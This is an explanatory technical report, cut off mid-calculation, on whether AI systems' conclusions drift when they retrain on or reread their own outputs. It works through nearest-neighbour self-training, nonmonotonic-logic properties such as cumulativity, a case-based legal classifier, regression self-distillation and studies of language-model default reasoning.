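# Whether AI systems' inferences stay stable when they learn from their own outputs

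## What it means for a system to learn from its own outputs

Many AI systems produce material that they or their successors later learn from. A classifier can consult examples that include its own earlier guesses, a language model can train on text that a previous model wrote, and an assistant can retrieve its own notes when it searches its memory. An *own output* is any answer, label or text that a system, or an earlier version of it, produced. This report examines what happens to a system's other conclusions after it receives an own output as input.

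The difficulty appears even in a very small classifier that sorts positions on a line into plus and minus. A person has given it two labelled examples, plus at position 0 and minus at position 10. It gives each new position the label of the closest example, a method called *nearest neighbour*. Position 4 is four steps from 0 and six from 10, so the classifier labels it plus. It labels position 6 minus because 10 is closer than 0, and the dividing line is at 5.

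If the system now records its own answer, "4 is plus", beside the two human labels, position 6 is two steps from a plus (at 4) and four steps from a minus (at 10). Position 6 therefore flips to plus, and the dividing line moves from 5 to 7. The recorded answer followed from the two original labels, yet it overturned another answer that followed from the same labels. If the system had recorded "6 is minus" instead, the line would have moved to 3 and position 4 would have flipped to minus. If it had recorded both answers together, the line would have stayed at 5. *Drift* is a change of this kind, which comes from reused outputs and not from new evidence.

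People do build classifiers that work this way. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method: train a classifier on labelled examples, let it label more examples, keep the labels whose margin (a measure of confidence) exceeds a threshold, add them to the labelled data and train again. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) mentions experiments that applied self-training to a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, the method used in the example above. A confidence threshold does not by itself prevent the drift. Suppose the classifier records a plus only when the nearest plus is more than two steps closer than the nearest minus. If the new pluses are close enough together, each one passes the test, and they can creep from 0 almost to 8, moving the dividing line almost to 9.

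The designer may want the boundary to creep in this way. Amini and colleagues explain that self-training methods aim to put the boundary where examples are sparse. If the positions that occur in practice cluster between 0 and 8 and then stop, a line near 9 is probably better than a line at 5. So the flip at position 6 is drift, but the two original labels are not enough to determine whether it is also harmful.

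### How an output gets back in

The nearest-neighbour classifier consults a stored list of examples, but most current AI systems use neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that data in a neural network pass through layers of connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Developers of large models first do this over billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio (pre-training), then refine the result with narrower sets of examples or with rewards for desirable outputs (post-training). Ordinary use after training does not change the weights.

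A language model is a network that predicts text. In the standard definition, given in *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2026), the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on all the tokens before it. It writes by drawing one token, adding it to the text, and predicting again. The text it reads before each prediction is its *context*. Models can also learn a new task from a few worked examples in the context, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

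A system's output can return to it by three routes. It can enter the weights, when developers train a model on text that it or a predecessor wrote, or reward it for some of its answers and not for others. It can enter the context, which happens whenever a model writes more than one token, since each token becomes part of what the model reads next. Earlier answers in a long conversation return in the same way, and a model that learns from examples in its context may treat them as examples. The output can also go into a store that the system searches later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both models with access to external databases of recent facts and agents with memory tools. A retrieved passage enters the context, so the store is in a sense a delayed version of the context route. But a stored note remains after the conversation that produced it ends, and a different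 model may read it.

In the nearest-neighbour example, the training data and the store are the same list, so the effect of a recorded answer is easy to calculate. This is much harder with a network, because one more training example can slightly change a great many weights, and nobody can tell from the weights which other answers will change.

The effect of learning from its own outputs depends partly on whether something other than the system has checked them. This *verifier* can be a proof checker, a test, a person or another model, and it may make mistakes. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of model-generated data gave substantially better results than the unverified data, and in some settings better results than the full human-written dataset.

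What happens to the older data also matters. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) distinguishes two ways to retrain: *replace*, where each new model learns only from the previous model's outputs, and *accumulate*, where the outputs are added to all the earlier data. On the line, if the classifier replaces its two human labels with the single record "4 is plus", every position becomes plus, including 10. If it accumulates, it keeps the human label at 10, so that position remains minus however many plus labels are added closer to it. Developers can also fix the ratio of model output to human data. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write each round's training mixture as a share λ of model output and a share 1 − λ of human data, so λ = 1 corresponds to replacing everything.

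The number of rounds also matters. Xie and Hu contrast a single round of distillation, in which a student model learns once from a teacher's outputs, with model collapse, the degradation of a model over several generations of training on model-written data. An error that is tolerable after one round can become the starting point of the next. In the example, recording "4 is plus" moves the line from 5 to 7. With the line at 7, the system can record "6 is plus", which moves the line to 8.

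### Adding a conclusion to the premises

Logicians studied a closely related problem long before large language models existed. Deduction in mathematics is *monotonic*, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Everyday inference is *nonmonotonic*. Most people who are told that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, but they drop that conclusion when they learn that Tweety is a penguin.

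A penguin is news, and news may reasonably overturn things. The classifier's situation is more peculiar, because the added premise is something it had already concluded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives two rules that apply to precisely this situation:

- *Cautious monotonicity*: if B and C both follow from A, then C also follows from A and B together. Adding a conclusion to the premises removes no other conclusion.
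- *Cut*: if B follows from A, and C follows from A and B together, then C follows from A alone. Adding a conclusion to the premises creates no new conclusion.

Here, "follows" means "follows plausibly", so further information could overturn the conclusion. An inference system that obeys both rules has the property of *cumulativity*.

In the classic treatment, *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990), Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor argue for the rules of cautious monotonicity and cut using the example of a racehorse called Fireball. If someone expects rain tonight and also expects Fireball to win tomorrow, they suggest, then surely this person expects Fireball to win even if it rains (cautious monotonicity). If someone expects rain, and expects Fireball to win if it rains, then this person simply expects Fireball to win (cut).

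Kraus and colleagues combine cautious monotonicity and cut to prove that if B plausibly follows from A, then "A and B" has the same plausible consequences as A. Given that B follows from A, cautious monotonicity makes every consequence of A a consequence of "A and B", and cut makes every consequence of "A and B" a consequence of A. They draw the practical conclusion that a reasoner who learns a fact it already expected does not need to revise any beliefs.

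The nearest-neighbour classifier violates both rules. It violates cautious monotonicity because "6 is minus" followed from the human labels but no longer follows once "4 is plus" is added to them. It also violates cut, since "6 is plus" follows from the enlarged list but did not follow from the original one. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021), in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)*, treat the training set as the premises and each prediction as a conclusion. They show that cautious monotonicity, cut and cumulativity are equivalent for classifiers, because a classifier gives exactly one answer to every question and so can gain a new answer only by losing the old one. They call a classifier that meets this requirement "closed" under self-training. Their proof assumes that the same data always yield the same classifier, which is not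 true of networks whose training involves random choices.

Lehmann's *Nonmonotonic Logics and Semantics* adds the property of *idempotence*, which means that drawing conclusions from the complete set of one's conclusions yields no new ones. Lehmann proves that idempotence and cautious monotonicity together give cumulativity. The classifier on the line has idempotence because, if it records its answer for every position at once, each position becomes its own nearest example and no answer changes. Its answers can change when it records only some of them, and a real system can never record them all.

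It is debatable whether a learning system should obey these rules. Kraus and colleagues, following the logician Dov Gabbay, argue for cautious monotonicity on the grounds that if A is reason enough to believe both B and C, then A and B together should be reason enough to believe C. Cut is more open to doubt because it treats a conclusion as no less secure than its premises, and Gabbay himself later proposed a weaker rule. The harder problem, as Kraus and colleagues note, is that both rules fail if "B plausibly follows from A" means that the probability of B given A exceeds some threshold.

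A reasoner might know that the line has a single dividing point, with plus on its left and minus on its right, and consider every location between 0 and 10 equally likely. Position 4 is then plus with probability 60 per cent and position 6 is minus with probability 60 per cent, so with a threshold of one half the reasoner accepts both conclusions. Suppose a person then checks position 4 and finds that it is plus. The dividing point must lie between 4 and 10, and two thirds of that stretch is beyond 6. The probability that 6 is plus therefore rises from 40 to 67 per cent, and the reasoner reverses its conclusion about 6, as the nearest-neighbour classifier did.

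The reasoner was justified in changing its conclusion, because the *verified* output carried information even though the reasoner expected it. Cautious monotonicity would have forbidden this change. The same change would have been an error if nobody had checked position 4 and the reasoner had merely written down its own guess and read it back as a fact. The nearest-neighbour classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, because its list does not show where a label came from.

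### Three standards of stability

Cumulativity is the strictest of several standards of stability. It requires that none of a system's conclusions change when the system learns from its own outputs. A system can meet this standard by ignoring its outputs altogether, but then it also keeps its mistakes.

A looser standard requires only that predictions stay the same on average. Suppose the probabilistic reasoner draws a label for position 4 at random from its own predictions and then treats the label as data. It draws plus 60 per cent of the time, which raises the probability of plus at 6 to two thirds. It draws minus the other 40 per cent of the time, which lowers that probability to zero, because everything to the right of a minus is minus. The average is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.4, the same as the original probability. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. The reasoner has it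 even though a single draw of plus flips its conclusion about position 6. It loses the property if it always records its likeliest answer, because it then records plus every time, and no draws of minus offset the rise from 40 to 67 per cent at position 6.

The remaining standard is that accuracy does not fall, and checking this requires knowing the correct answers. In the earlier example, the nearest-neighbour classifier's line moved from 5 to 7. With test positions spread evenly from 0 to 10, that move raises accuracy from 80 to 100 per cent if the true line is at 7, and lowers it from 100 to 80 per cent if the true line is at 5. If the true line is at 6, accuracy stays at 90 per cent, although a fifth of the answers have changed.

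Steady averages do not guarantee accuracy. Ott analyses a loop in which one fits a bell curve to data, draws a fresh sample from the curve, fits a new curve to that sample alone, and repeats. The fitted mean and variance are both martingales, meaning that the expected value of each after the next round equals its current value. But Ott proves that the curve collapses unless the samples grow fast enough from round to round or the older data stay in use. The average variance holds steady across many runs because a few very wide curves balance the many whose spread is shrinking to nothing. A developer has only one run, and it will probably be one of those that shrink.

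Accuracy is usually an average over questions, which can hide changes in individual answers. Ott recounts earlier experiments in which models in the early phase of model collapse began to under-represent rare patterns while their average performance still looked stable. Such a model would pass a test made up mostly of common cases, even though it had lost some of its earlier conclusions about rare ones.

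## A legal-case classifier that changes a verdict after recording another of its own

The nearest-neighbour classifier drifts because a recorded answer becomes an example in a new position. Paulino-Passos and Toni found similar drift in a classifier that treats past cases as arguments for or against a verdict, rather than measuring distances. It belongs to a family of methods first designed for legal reasoning, another of which has predicted which bills pass the UK Parliament. The classifier is deterministic and small enough to work through by hand, so you can follow each step by which recording one verdict changes another.

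### How the classifier reaches a verdict

A past case consists of a set of features and an outcome. Paulino-Passos and Toni illustrate this with a simplified criminal law, in which the features are facts such as homicide or self-defence, and the outcome is guilty or not guilty. A default case, with no features and the outcome not guilty, represents the presumption of innocence.

One case is more specific than another if it has all the other's features and at least one more. A more specific case attacks a less specific one with the opposite outcome, unless a case between them in specificity has the attacker's outcome. The default case is the least specific, so convictions can attack it. A new defendant's case attacks every past case that has a feature the defendant lacks, which excludes irrelevant precedents.

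The classifier determines the verdict by first accepting every case that nothing attacks. It then accepts any case whose attackers are all attacked by cases it has already accepted, and repeats this step until it can accept no more. The verdict is not guilty if it has accepted the default case, and guilty otherwise.

Suppose the only precedent is a conviction for homicide. The classifier then predicts guilty for a new defendant who killed in self-defence, because the conviction attacks the default and nothing attacks the conviction. If the court acquits this defendant, the acquittal joins the past cases and attacks the conviction whenever a later defendant also acted in self-defence. The classifier then predicts not guilty for such defendants. The method should work this way, because the court's decision contradicted the prediction and so gave the classifier new information.

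### Two defendants

The trouble starts when the classifier records a verdict that it had predicted. Suppose the courts have decided four cases:

- homicide: guilty
- homicide, self-defence: not guilty
- defamation: guilty
- defamation, true allegation: not guilty

The first new defendant committed homicide in self-defence and also defamed someone. The acquittal for a true allegation is irrelevant because this defendant's allegation was not true. Nothing else attacks the defamation conviction, which attacks the default, so the classifier predicts guilty.

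The second defendant has the same three features plus a fourth, that the allegation was true. All four precedents now apply. Nothing attacks the two acquittals, and they defeat the two convictions, so the default survives and the classifier predicts not guilty.

Now the system records its first prediction, "homicide, self-defence, defamation: guilty", as a decided case. This case is more specific than the self-defence acquittal and has the opposite outcome, so it attacks and defeats that acquittal. The acquittal no longer blocks the homicide conviction from attacking the default, so the second defendant's verdict changes to guilty.

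The two verdicts have different reasons. The first defendant was guilty because of the defamation alone, and the self-defence precedent remained in force. But the record of that case contains only the features and the verdict, so in later cases it works like a ruling that self-defence does not excuse homicide when the defendant has also defamed someone. The second defendant, who has an excuse for both acts, is then guilty because of the homicide.

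The order of recording matters too. If the system records the second defendant's acquittal first, neither verdict changes, because the acquittal is more specific than the first defendant's conviction and attacks it as soon as the conviction enters the list. Paulino-Passos and Toni call this dependence on order strange, but add that whether it is wrong depends on what the features mean.

An earlier version of the work, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2020), *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*, contains a theorem that helps locate the problem. If no two past cases contradict each other, and the most specific precedents that apply to a defendant all agree, the classifier gives their outcome. Before the classifier records the conviction, the second defendant's most specific precedents are the two acquittals, which agree. Afterwards they are the recorded conviction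 and the true-allegation acquittal, which disagree, so the theorem no longer applies.

### Any deterministic classifier as a set of inferences

Paulino-Passos and Toni apply the same test to any deterministic classifier, treating its labelled examples as premises and its predictions as conclusions. If the classifier assigns x one label, the conclusions also include "x does not have label y" for every other label y. So for any statement that x has a particular label, either the statement or its negation follows from the examples, but never both.

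That is why cautious monotonicity, cut and cumulativity are equivalent for classifiers. They are also equivalent to *rational monotonicity*, which requires a conclusion to survive the addition of any premise that the old premises do not rule out. In most nonmonotonic logics, this is a stronger requirement than cautious monotonicity. For example, "Tweety is brown" neither follows from "Tweety is a bird" nor conflicts with it, so only rational monotonicity guarantees that "Tweety flies" still follows when someone adds that Tweety is brown. But a classifier predicts every label it does not reject, so the only additions that rational monotonicity covers are the classifier's own predictions, which cautious monotonicity also covers.

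The equivalence also explains why cautious monotonicity is the same as being closed under self-training. If adding one of the classifier's own labels changes no prediction, the enlarged data define the same classifier, and its next label is one the original would have given. Repeating this step shows that adding any number of its own labels, in any order, changes no prediction. Conversely, a classifier is not closed if adding even one of its own labels changes any prediction, as happens here with the two defendants.

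### Keeping only the surprising cases

Paulino-Passos and Toni repair the classifier by filtering the past cases before it uses them. A case is *surprising* if the other kept cases do not predict its outcome. It is *sufficient* if adding it makes the classifier predict that outcome. The repaired classifier works through the past cases from the least to the most specific and keeps a case only if the ones kept so far predict the wrong outcome for it.

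In the example, the classifier starts with the default, which is to predict not guilty for everyone. The convictions for homicide and for defamation are surprising, so it keeps them. From those cases it would predict guilty for a defendant who acted in self-defence and for one whose allegation was true, so the two acquittals are also surprising and it keeps them. The recorded case "homicide, self-defence, defamation: guilty" comes last. The classifier already predicts guilty for this case from the ones it has kept, so it drops it, and the second defendant remains not guilty.

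The general argument has the same form. Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that if the past cases contain no contradictions, exactly one subset of them is "concise", meaning it contains all the surprising and sufficient cases and no others. The repaired classifier bases every prediction on this subset. Its own predictions are unsurprising by definition, so the old subset is still concise after one of them joins the list. Since only one subset can be concise, the classifier keeps using the same cases and gives the same answers. It can still learn from a court decision that contradicts its prediction, because that decision is surprising.

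The argument requires the concise subset to be unique, which it may not be with other classifiers. For example, the nearest-neighbour classifier starts with human labels of plus at 0 and minus at 10, then records its own label of plus at 4. The labels at 0 and 10 form a concise subset because they predict plus at 4, but the labels at 4 and 10 also form one because they predict plus at 0. The first subset puts the dividing line at 5 and the second puts it at 7. Choosing between them requires a record of which label came first. The legal classifier does not need this record because specificity puts its cases in a fixed order.

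Sufficiency matters when past cases contradict each other. Suppose one court convicted for homicide and another acquitted on the same facts. In the original classifier, the two cases attack each other and neither is accepted. The verdict is still guilty, because the classifier does not accept the default either. The repaired classifier keeps the conviction, which is surprising given the default, and drops the unsurprising acquittal. It reaches the same verdict, with an accepted precedent to support it. Because the rule favours whichever record departs from the existing prediction, it may keep the mistaken one.

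Paulino-Passos and Toni also tried both versions on 32 published cases from US trade-secrets law, in which a plaintiff accuses a defendant of misusing confidential commercial information. Each case lists factors that favour one side or the other. The winner would presumably still have won if the loser had had fewer factors in its favour, so they turned each case into several, pairing all the winner's factors with every possible selection of the loser's. The number of resulting cases grows exponentially, so the method would not scale to large collections.

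The two versions give identical predictions on these cases, but they differ when the system records a prediction. In one hypothetical new case, the plaintiff disclosed information during negotiations, but the defendant knew it was confidential and sold an identical product. Two further factors favour the defendant, but the original classifier predicts a win for the plaintiff. A second case adds one more factor in the defendant's favour, and the classifier predicts a win for the defendant. If the system records the first prediction, however, it predicts a win for the plaintiff in the second case too. A lawyer who wanted the plaintiff to win both could get that result by having the cases heard in that order, without offering any new argument. The repaired classifier drops the first case as unsurprising, so recording it does not change the second prediction. The example proves that someone could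 exploit the order of cases, but not how often the chance would arise. Paulino-Passos and Toni did not compare the accuracy of the two versions, and they point out that the logical properties need not make predictions better.

### When a lost conclusion is a fault

The flipped verdict is not necessarily an error. The reasoner with a single dividing point was right to drop one conclusion when a person confirmed another, and the same can happen at a much higher threshold. Suppose a system concludes any statement with a probability of at least 0.9. Of ten equally likely situations, statement B fails in one, statement C fails in another, and both hold in the remaining eight. The probability that both are true is 0.8, but B and C each have probability 0.9, so the system concludes each of them.

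It then learns that B is true, which rules out the one situation where B is false. C was true in that situation, so it now holds in eight of the nine that remain. Its probability falls to 0.8/0.9, or 0.889, and the system no longer concludes C. The system is right to drop C, since keeping its probability at 0.9 would have been a mistake. *Bayesian Entailment Hypothesis* (2020) accepts this consequence. It defines a form of inference from Bayesian probabilities that obeys neither cautious monotonicity nor cut, and introduces weaker versions of both.

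A system can lose only so much confidence in a conclusion this way. If its threshold is t, C is false with probability at most 1 − t and B is true with probability at least t, so the probability that C is false given B is at most (1 − t)/t. With a threshold of 0.9 that is 11 per cent, so the example above is already the worst case. The limit is about 1 per cent with a threshold of 0.99 and 67 per cent with 0.6, which the reasoner on the line reached. So if a system concludes only what it is nearly certain of, and its probabilities are sound, learning one expected fact should barely change its confidence in its other conclusions, and a large reversal suggests that something else has gone wrong.

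The failure of cut is more dangerous for a system that reuses its outputs. Suppose the system accepts statements with a probability of at least 0.9. B has probability 0.9, and C has probability 0.9 if B is true and is certainly false otherwise. The probability of C is then 0.81, so the system should not conclude it. But if the system first writes B down as a premise, C passes the threshold and can be written down as a premise for the next statement. If each statement depends on the one before in the same way, the seventh has a probability of 0.48, although every one of them passed the test at 0.9.

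As in the example of the line, the system should lose C only if someone has checked B. If B is just the system's own recorded conclusion, C should stay at 0.9. The legal classifier's first prediction followed mechanically from the four precedents, so recording it added no information about the law, and the flipped verdict was a fault. The repair doesn't distinguish checked results from the system's own conclusions either. It would drop a real court's conviction of the first defendant as readily as the classifier's own guess, because the classifier had already predicted that verdict.

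It is debatable whether an expected court decision adds new information. Paulino-Passos and Toni discuss a finding by the legal theorists John Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon that a judge who merely follows a precedent can change the law, and reply that this is compatible with cautious monotonicity. Following a precedent may bind later judges more tightly, but it never reverses an outcome that precedent already required. It also binds them more tightly only when the judge was free to distinguish the precedent, because choosing to follow it gives later courts information that a forced decision would not.

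Cautious monotonicity suits a notion of "follows" based on normality better than one based on a probability threshold. In the models that Kraus and colleagues use, a statement follows from some premises if it holds in all the most normal situations in which the premises hold. If B holds in all of those situations, learning B removes none of them, so every other conclusion still follows. However, Kraus and colleagues cite David Makinson's proof that default logic, one of the best-known systems for reasoning with defaults, sometimes violates cautious monotonicity.

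A system that cannot tell evidence from its own conclusions could record where each statement came from. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) mentions truth maintenance systems, which date from 1979 and do this by tracking the justification for each belief as assumptions change. With such a record, the legal classifier could trace its conviction of the first defendant to the defamation precedent, and it would have no reason to use that conviction against the plea of self-defence.

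### What tests of language models measure

One could test a language model directly by asking it for two conclusions from some premises, adding one of them to the premises, and checking whether the model still draws the other. No published experiment appears to have done this. Psychologists have come closer with people. *Is human reasoning about nonmonotonic conditionals probabilistically coherent?* reports three experiments on rules for statements of the form "if A, normally B", including the rule called cut, and suggests that people reason nonmonotonically.

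*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) treats a language model's prompt as a set of firm constraints and a ranking of the interpretations that satisfy them. The prompt's consequences are whatever holds in all the top-ranked interpretations. The paper proves that adding one of these consequences to the prompt leaves the others unchanged, provided the same interpretations remain top-ranked. But new text can also change the ranking, and then earlier conclusions may no longer hold. Only experiments can show whether a trained model treats its own earlier sentence as a restatement or as something that changes the ranking.

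The existing tests use premises that the testers wrote. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2024) reports the test closest in form to cautious monotonicity. Leidinger and colleagues gave seven medium-sized models a conversation that already contained a "yes" to a generalisation such as "Birds fly". They then added a supporting example, such as "Owls fly", and asked about the generalisation again. Agreement fell significantly for every model. With abstract statements ("Birds have property P", then "Eagles have property P"), Mixtral maintained its agreement less than 10 per cent of the time. Anyone who accepts the claim about birds should expect the claim about eagles, so the models appear to drop one conclusion after another is added. But Leidinger and colleagues did not check whether the models would have drawn the conclusion about eagles on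 their own. A reader might also take the mention of eagles as a hint that other birds differ.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning. On the 15 least controversial patterns, the best models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered about 96 per cent of the questions correctly, while several others did little better than chance. One pattern asks whether we can still expect Tweety, a bird, to fly after learning that Tweety is a sparrow. "Tweety is a sparrow" does not follow from "Tweety is a bird", so this pattern is closer to a test of rational monotonicity than of cautious monotonicity. A test of cautious monotonicity would compare a model's answers with its own earlier ones, but the score here measures agreement with experts.

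A model could also pass a test of cautious monotonicity by never changing its answers. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) use a program that generates conversations about invented words, adds one fact at a time and computes the correct answer after each. In one set of tasks, GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1 per cent of the irrelevant facts. In the default-reasoning tasks, however, it answered correctly only 3.5 per cent of the time when a new fact defeated a conclusion it had reached. In *DeFAb*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) test stability and revision together by asking models for hypotheses that override a default while preserving unrelated expectations. The best model solved 65 per cent of the problems, but only 23.5 per cent when scored on its worst result across four ways of presenting the problem. A simple rule-based program solved all of them.

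Two of these studies contain indirect evidence about how a model's own text affects it. Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked models to reason step by step before answering. Among models that had scored above 75 per cent without doing so, this lowered accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, although one version of GPT-4o gained 17 points. Sadhu and colleagues report that a newer model, Qwen3-32B, was 67 points more accurate on facts that supported its conclusion than on facts that defeated it, but that extended reasoning reduced this gap to 1 point.

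Sadhu and colleagues also changed the order of their questions. After a fact that defeated a conclusion, they asked the model whether the conclusion still held and whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it. Gemma-4-31B correctly said "weakened" 97 per cent of the time when the question about whether the conclusion held came first, and 26 per cent when it came second. Having its own answer to that question in its context may have helped the model, but so may having read an extra question, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

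## A regression refitted to its own predictions

The repaired legal classifier stays stable by discarding every case it already predicts. Some regression methods, which predict numbers rather than categories, stay stable without discarding anything. They choose the function with the smallest total loss, which is its error on the data, usually plus a penalty that favours simpler functions. If one of the chosen function's exact predictions is added to the data, that function still has the smallest total loss.

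### Why an exact prediction changes nothing

Let f be the function with the smallest total loss on the original data. If we add a data point labeled with f's prediction, each function's new total is its old total plus its error at the new point. Since f has the smallest old total and zero error at the new point, no other function can have a smaller new total, and if none tied with f before, none does now. The same argument works for any number of added predictions, in any order, so the method satisfies cumulativity for outputs of this kind.

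Suppose a predictor multiplies its input x by a weight w, and is fitted to one data point, x = 1 and y = 2, with a penalty of w². The total loss is (w − 2)² + w², which is smallest at w = 1. Adding the prediction (x = 1, y = 1) as a second data point makes the total loss (w − 2)² + (w − 1)² + w², which is also smallest at w = 1. Adding a thousand copies of the prediction wouldn't change the weight either.

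The idea goes back at least to *Smoothing Noisy Data with Spline Functions* (Craven and Wahba, 1979), which addresses how strongly to smooth a curve drawn through noisy measurements. You can test a given amount of smoothing by leaving out each measurement in turn, fitting a curve to the rest, and checking how well it predicts the missing one. Craven and Wahba proved that if you replace the missing measurement with the curve's own prediction and refit to the full set, you get the same curve. Xiang and Wahba (1996) call this the "leaving-out-one lemma" in *A Generalized Approximate Cross Validation for Smoothing Splines with Non-Gaussian Data*.

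Craven and Wahba used the lemma to avoid refitting. For each measurement, let a be the amount the fit at that point moves when its label moves by one unit. The error on the left-out measurement is then the ordinary error divided by 1 − a. If a returned label is slightly wrong, a is also the fraction of its error that passes into the fit. In the example, changing the label from 1 to 1 + e changes the best weight to 1 + e/3, so a is one third. When e is zero on average, so is the change in the fit, and the regression has the martingale property, although any single noisy label still moves it.

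### Training on the predictions alone

The lemma applies only if the original data stay in the training set. In the example, the penalty pulls the weight towards 0 and the human label pulls it towards 2, so they balance at 1. If the developer replaces the human label with the prediction (x = 1, y = 1), the total becomes (w − 1)² + w² and the weight falls to 0.5. Repeating the replacement brings it to 0.25. The weight keeps shrinking because each new fit applies the penalty again to a prediction that already includes its effect.

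Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analysed this process for a large class of regressions. They call it *self-distillation*, which means training a new model of the same design on the old model's predictions. They write the fitted function as a sum of basic patterns, each with a strength d set by the data and the form of the penalty. If the penalty has coefficient c, each round multiplies a pattern's contribution by d/(c + d). In the one-point example, c and d are both 1, so each round halves the fitted weight.

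Weak patterns therefore fade fastest. With c = 1, five fits leave 59 per cent of a pattern with strength 9, but only 3 per cent of one with strength 1. A single fit with a heavier penalty is less selective. If it kept the same 59 per cent of the strong pattern, it would keep 14 per cent of the weak one.

Refitting can help at first because it suppresses weak patterns the most, and noise in the labels often shows up in those patterns. When Mobahi and colleagues fitted 11 noisy points from a sine curve, the early rounds improved the fit before later ones flattened it too much. After four fits, the solution collapsed to exactly zero everywhere, because they allowed each fit the same training error and the labels eventually became so small that a flat line at zero was within that tolerance. With a constant penalty, the fit would approach zero without reaching it. With no penalty and a function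 that passes through every point, the predictions equal the labels, so refitting changes nothing.

They also ran more than ten rounds of self-distillation on two kinds of image-recognition network. Accuracy on the original training labels fell over the rounds, while accuracy on new images rose at first and then declined. So a loop can improve for a while even as it loses more and more of its original conclusions, and a developer who stopped after one or two rounds would see the improvement but not the later decline.

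Developers can also mix human labels with the model's own predictions. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) studies this mix in a regression with a squared penalty and shows that the new fit lies on a straight line between the old fit and the fit to predictions alone. In the example, equal shares give a weight of 0.75, halfway between 1 and 0.5.

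This result differs from the lemma, which kept the weight at 1 when the data contained one label of each kind, because Dang and colleagues average the errors over the data and keep the penalty constant, so two data points count for no more than one. The lemma uses the sum of the errors, so the penalty matters less as data accumulate. If the developer averages the errors and adds more and more copies of the prediction, the weight falls from 1 towards 0.5. Craven and Wahba avoid this problem by dividing by the full number of measurements even when they leave one out.

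The slide can help if the original penalty was too weak, but it hurts if the penalty was too strong. Suppose the correct weight is 0.8. The first fit, 1, is too high, and giving the predictions a 40 per cent share lowers it to 0.8. If the correct weight is 1.5, any positive share makes the fit worse, and the best share is −100 per cent, which pushes the fit away from its own predictions. Dang and colleagues prove the general rule that the best share is positive when a slightly heavier penalty would reduce the error on new data, and negative when a slightly heavier penalty would increase that error. On the real datasets they tried, the best share lay between 0 and 100 per cent only for a narrow range of penalties.

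### Three ways to label a coin

So far the returned label has been a number that the model can match exactly. A classifier can return its answer in several forms, and the form makes a large difference. Suppose a predictor has seen 7 heads in 10 coin tosses and gives heads a probability of 0.7. It then labels ten more unobserved tosses and adds them to its data.

| Labels it adds | New probability of heads |
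|---|---|
| Ten labels of "0.7 heads" | 14/20 = 0.7 |
| Ten labels drawn at random with a 0.7 chance of heads | 0.7 on average, usually between 0.63 and 0.77 |
| Ten labels of "heads", its most likely answer | 17/20 = 0.85 |

Only the first row satisfies the lemma. The usual loss for probabilities is smallest when the predicted probability equals the label, so a label of 0.7 leaves the prediction at 0.7. Xiang and Wahba prove the lemma for yes-or-no data using the predicted average as the returned label, rather than a yes or a no. But the loss on a label of "heads" is smallest at a probability of 1, so each such label raises the prediction. A second batch of ten would raise it from 0.85 to 0.9, and further batches would bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

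*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes the same effect with photographs of female healthcare workers. Two thirds are nurses and one third are doctors, but nobody can tell which from the photographs. The most accurate classifier labels every new photograph "nurse", so adding its labels to the training data raises the share of nurses. A classifier that assigns "nurse" at random two thirds of the time is less accurate but keeps the share constant.

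They also prove a limit on the drift. Suppose a model's predictions never differ in bias from its training data by more than δ, and each round adds m new human labels and k model labels. The bias then stays within δ(m + k)/m of its original value, however many rounds there are. With nine model labels for every human one, the limit is ten times δ. A classifier that always gives the majority label can have a δ of up to one half, so the limit barely constrains its bias. There is no limit if no new human labels are added.

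Some classifiers behave like samplers even though they output only their top answer. Taori and Hashimoto draw on earlier work that found this in networks that fit their training data exactly. A nearest-neighbour classifier can do the same, because it copies the label of the closest training example. If two thirds of the photographs in a similar-looking group show nurses, the closest match will be a nurse about two thirds of the time, so the labels come out in roughly the right proportion. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, an image classifier stayed stable under feedback, as their theory predicted, while a system that labelled people's roles in pictures significantly amplified gender bias.

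### Many rounds with fresh noise

Refitting a regression to labels sampled from its own predictions doesn't change the fit on average, but the sampling noise can build up over many rounds. The rate depends on whether the developer replaces the old data each round or adds to it. The calculation is short for a model that estimates a single number by averaging its data, with no regularization penalty.

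In the first round, the model averages a set of human measurements and gets μ + e₁, where μ is the correct value and e₁ is the average noise in that set, with variance v. In each later round, the model generates a new dataset of the same size, in which each value is its current estimate plus fresh noise. The average of the dataset in round t is therefore the previous estimate plus eₜ, where eₜ also has variance v.

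If the developer replaces the data each round, the new estimate is the average of the newest dataset. After T rounds, the estimate is μ + e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T. The noise terms are independent, so their variances add up to T × v, which after 100 rounds is 100 times the variance after the first.

If the developer accumulates the data, the new estimate is the average of all T datasets. The first T − 1 of these average to the previous estimate, and the newest averages to the previous estimate plus e_T. Since the newest dataset is one part in T of the total, the new estimate is the previous one plus e_T/T. This is the lemma with noise added: without e_T, the estimate would not move at all. Dividing noise by T divides its variance by T squared, so the total variance is

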